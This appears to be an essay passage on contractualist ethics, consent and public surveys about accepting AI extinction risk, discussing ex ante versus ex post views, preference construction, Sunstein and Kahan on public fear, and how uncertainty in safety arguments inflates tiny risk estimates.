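Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon think an action is right if people could justify it to everyone on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person can object only on her own behalf, so a million people's headaches never add up to an objection as strong as one person's death. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) describes a dispute about how this applies to risk. The ex ante view bases people's objections on their prospects before anyone knows what will happen, while the ex post view bases them on how things turn out for each person.

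Sophia Reibetanz devised a case that favours the ex post view. A field contains one landmine, and 100 labourers are about to work there. Only you can remove the mine, but doing so would give you pneumonia. The explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim as pneumonia would be for you. Beforehand, each labourer has a 1% chance of hitting the mine, so each has an objection only a tenth as strong as yours, and on the ex ante view you may leave the mine where it is. Reibetanz thought this was wrong because one labourer will certainly be injured, and not knowing which one is no reason to discount his complaint.

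The philosopher Johann Frick gives a case that supports the opposite conclusion. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Most people would choose the riskier vaccine, and so would an ex ante contractualist. But about 1,000 children would die, and each would have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. The ex post view therefore seems to require the vaccine that leaves a million children disabled.

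The ex ante view has an ugly implication too, because it could permit a government to force a few people, chosen by lot, into dangerous medical experiments if the research improved everyone's prospects before the draw.

The two views also treat extinction differently from scattered deaths. In the table, each person faces the same chance of dying in both cases.

| | Separate one-in-a-million risks for 8 billion people | A one-in-a-million risk that all 8 billion die together |
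|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that at least one person dies | Practically certain | 1 in a million |
| Chance that everyone dies | Practically zero | 1 in a million |

An ex ante contractualist would judge the two cases alike and accept either if each person's expected benefit was worth more than the 24 minutes of life she can expect to lose. On the ex post view, the separate risks are harder to justify, because about 8,000 people will die and their complaints count in full. If nobody would die under the alternative, those complaints are decisive. The extinction risk, however, will probably kill nobody. Reibetanz suggested discounting a complaint by the probability of the harm when nobody knows whether anyone will be harmed, so her version would more readily permit a risk of extinction than 8,000 near-certain deaths.

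Few people would accept that ordering. It arises because contractualists consider only complaints that individuals can make on their own behalf. Each victim loses their own life in either case, and the end of humanity is not a further loss to any of them. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the deaths it involves needs a reason from outside contractualism.

### The people who refuse and the people nobody can ask

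If 90% of the world's people agreed to an extinction risk, 800 million would still have refused it. Contractualists who rely on consent would say that the majority can't overrule those 800 million. As Fried (2015) explains in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, the traditional requirement of unanimous hypothetical agreement is meant to stop people from weighing the total gains to some against losses to others. In practice, requiring unanimity would give every objector a veto. If 99.9% of people accepted the risk in order to get a cure for cancer, any one of the other 8 million could still block it.

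Democracies let majorities bind minorities on some matters but not others. A majority may approve a motorway knowing that some people will die on it, but it may not enrol the minority in a drug trial. A one-in-a-million extinction risk adds about as much to an American's chance of dying as three days of ordinary road risk, which makes it look more like the motorway. A 1% risk is closer to an extremely dangerous drug trial. A majority's authority therefore seems to depend on the size of the risk and on whether the losers can campaign to reverse the decision, as they can with a motorway but could not after an extinction.

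A majority that refuses AI also makes a decision for other people, including patients AI might have saved. The philosopher Tomi Francis argues that preventing a small risk of serious harm to very many people should sometimes come before saving a few people from certain harm. This argument could support refusing AI even if some people died as a result, though it would be weaker if AI could save millions.

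About 30% of the world's population is under 18, and pollsters mostly interview adults. Parents can consent for their children, but only within limits. If research offers healthy children no benefit, American rules generally allow it only when the risk is about as low as the risks of everyday life. A one-in-a-million risk would probably pass this test, but a 1% risk would not. Parents could reasonably accept more risk if AI offered their children large benefits, as a medical treatment does.

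Future people can't consent to anything done before they exist. People poisoned by nuclear waste could at least object later, but after an extinction nobody would be alive to object. Whether or not people who never exist should count, respondents can only state their own judgement about future generations, because those generations never appointed them to give permission on their behalf.

People in other countries could answer for themselves if someone asked them. Americans are about 4% of the world's population and Australians about 0.3%, so even a unanimous vote in either country would leave out nearly everyone at risk. The Swiss village that approved a nuclear waste repository also needed its canton's agreement, but no electorate larger than a country has a vote on AI.

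### If people construct their preferences

Consent is an act, and it can be valid even if the person would have decided differently on another day. A patient who agrees to surgery after hearing her chance of survival has consented, even though hearing her chance of death instead might have put her off. A referendum can bind a country even if the campaign changed many minds. But nobody agrees to be bound by a survey, so its value depends on whether it measures something respondents actually want.

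The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave reason for doubt in a 1973 experiment at a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers compared two bets, each worth nine chips on average. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Of those who chose the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. When people choose, they seem to focus mostly on the chance of winning, but when they set a price, they start from the size of the prize.

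Slovic and others concluded that people often construct preferences while answering, using whatever the question makes prominent. In 1991 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of views on this, from the view that people have a ready answer to any clearly worded question to the view that they have only a few basic values and must work out the rest. Most people have to work out a limit for extinction risk on the spot, so these limits probably belong near the second end of the range.

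Surveys may still reveal some real preferences. In a study by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, business students were asked to treat the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and consider paying it for goods such as wine and a keyboard. They then named the most they would pay. Students with above-median digits named prices 57% to 107% higher than the others, but more than 95% of students priced the better of two wines higher. They had stable views about which wine was better, but hardly any about what either was worth. If attitudes to extinction are similar, a government could learn that people want AI to be safer than it is, or that they consider one plan safer than another, but it should put little trust in a stated limit of 1%.

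Some researchers think careful work can produce numbers people would stand by. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote in 1993 that anyone who measures people's values should help build them, like an architect, rather than dig them up, like an archaeologist. An interviewer might point out that a respondent's limit for one AI system adds up to a high risk across 50 systems, then ask which figure she wants to change. She might settle on a limit she would give again a month later, when asked in a different format.

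This is a good reply to the claim that measurement is hopeless, but a team that helps people form their limits also influences what those limits are. If two teams using different methods led similar people to stable limits of 1% and one in a million, respectively, the stability would show only that both teams had been persuasive. The method would be much more convincing if independent teams reached similar limits, but apparently nobody has tried this for extinction risk.

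### Sunstein and Kahan on public fear

Sunstein, whose experiments on arsenic suggested that vivid descriptions make people neglect probability, argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that public fears often rest on mistakes. He wanted governments to leave more decisions about risk to experts who weigh costs and benefits and are protected from political pressure. Officials would still respond to people's values, but not to their factual errors.

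Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic, John Gastil and Donald Braman (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, replied that Sunstein had left out culture. They argue that people form beliefs about risk that fit their picture of a good society. Someone who distrusts large companies and dislikes inequality may find nuclear power dangerous partly for that reason, while someone who admires enterprise may find it safe. Experts who dismiss the fear as an error therefore also dismiss a view about how people should live. Kahan and colleagues admit that the best defence of Sunstein's plan could be that it would keep the law out of bitter conflicts between cultures.

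Sunstein answered that much of this is ordinary error, in which people believe what their friends believe and let their politics influence their judgement of facts. In their rejoinder, *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) say that worldviews also influence experts' assessments, and that a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing the public's.

The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) recounts how the dispute later led to an experiment. Kahan and others gave 1,111 Americans a table of made-up results and asked what it showed. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did much better than the rest. When the same figures were about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, they did better mainly if the correct answer suited their politics. Attempts to repeat the result have been mixed. If it holds, it supports both sides.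 People's values do lead them into plain mistakes, as Sunstein said, but skill with numbers doesn't prevent this, so experts may make the same mistakes.

Sunstein has the stronger case when the facts are well established. If a man refuses a vaccine because he thinks it contains a microchip, his refusal rests on a factual mistake rather than on values that officials should respect. The case is weaker for AI, where the specialists' median estimate of the risk of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. An official who wanted to correct the public would first have to decide which group was right.

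A survey can partly separate factual errors from value judgments by asking people who refuse a risk why they refuse, and whether they still would if they were sure the stated probability was correct. If they would then accept the risk, their objection was about the facts. But some may object that no private company should have the power to take such a risk, however small, and no forecast can refute that. A government might still overrule them, but it couldn't claim to be correcting a mistake.

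### Why a stated one in a million may mean much more

A respondent who refuses a one-in-a-million risk may also be doubting the number, and she would have good reason to. As with the colliders, the safety argument behind it may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include that possibility. The total chance is

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(catastrophe if sound) × *P*(sound) + *P*(catastrophe if flawed) × *P*(flawed)

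In one example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens, so the total risk is about 1,000 times the figure in the report.

Suppose an AI company calculates a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. If there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, and a 5% risk of extinction if it is, the total risk is about 1 in 2,000. That is 500 times the stated figure, and it raises the expected deaths from 8,000 to 4 million. Both inputs are guesses, but a 1% chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the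 best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives depend on getting them right.

To keep the total risk below two in a million, the company would need an argument with less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of being flawed. With two independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 10,000, and the total risk would fall to about six in a million. But two arguments about the same AI system may share an assumption, such as that the system will behave after release as it did in tests, and both would fail if that assumption were wrong.

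This correction matters much less for large estimates. If a report puts the risk at 5%, a small chance of error hardly changes the total. The correction also only raises tiny estimates, such as one in a million, because almost any mistake would mean the real risk is larger.

Hansson describes the same caution in everyday life. A man checks a revolver and says he knows it is empty. When someone points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he says no, and nobody would call him irrational. Hansson adds that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a large part of the risk.

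A question such as "Would you accept a one-in-a-million chance of extinction?" asks about a known risk, which no company could offer. People would face a risk that someone has estimated at one in a million. A person can accept the known risk and sensibly refuse the estimated one, so a yes in the survey wouldn't count as consent to the actual technology. Researchers could ask about both, and could vary whether the estimate comes from the company, a regulator or an independent group.

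### Permission, evidence and warning

A survey result could serve as an authorisation, as evidence for elected decision-makers, or as a warning that people refuse the risk. Authorisation is the most demanding use. A poll of 2,000 American adults includes about 1 in 130,000 of them, and the others have said nothing. A good sample can predict how the others would answer, but predicting someone's vote doesn't entitle anyone to cast it for her. A vote that everyone knew was binding would come closer to authorisation, though it would still leave out children, future people and foreigners.

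A survey used as evidence only has to measure opinion well enough to improve a decision that officials have the authority to make and must answer for. It doesn't have to meet the conditions of consent. The need for such evidence may grow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a statement from the same year that called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, until there is scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in". The statement gives no test for strong buy-in. If governments adopted such a condition, they would have to choose the question, the sample and the required majority before anyone knew the results. Otherwise a company could commission ten polls and present the most favourable one.

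A survey answer can serve as a warning even when it is too weak to count as consent. A doctor needs a patient's informed agreement before operating, but should stop and find out why if the patient says no, even if she seems confused. Similarly, a survey can undermine a company's claim that people have tacitly agreed to a risk or would agree if asked. Half of the Australians in Noetel's survey refused a 1% risk of catastrophe despite being offered 20 more years of life. This is poor evidence of what they think about a one-in-a-million risk, but a strong objection to the claim that the public would obviously accept 1%.

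When people refuse a risk in a survey, those who want to impose it have a duty to respond. They can correct any mistake behind the refusal, reduce the risk, share the benefits more fairly or ask again with a better question, but they can't go ahead and say that nobody objected. The refusal is not a veto, because it may rest on a mistake and because patients may die while they wait for a technology that others have refused.
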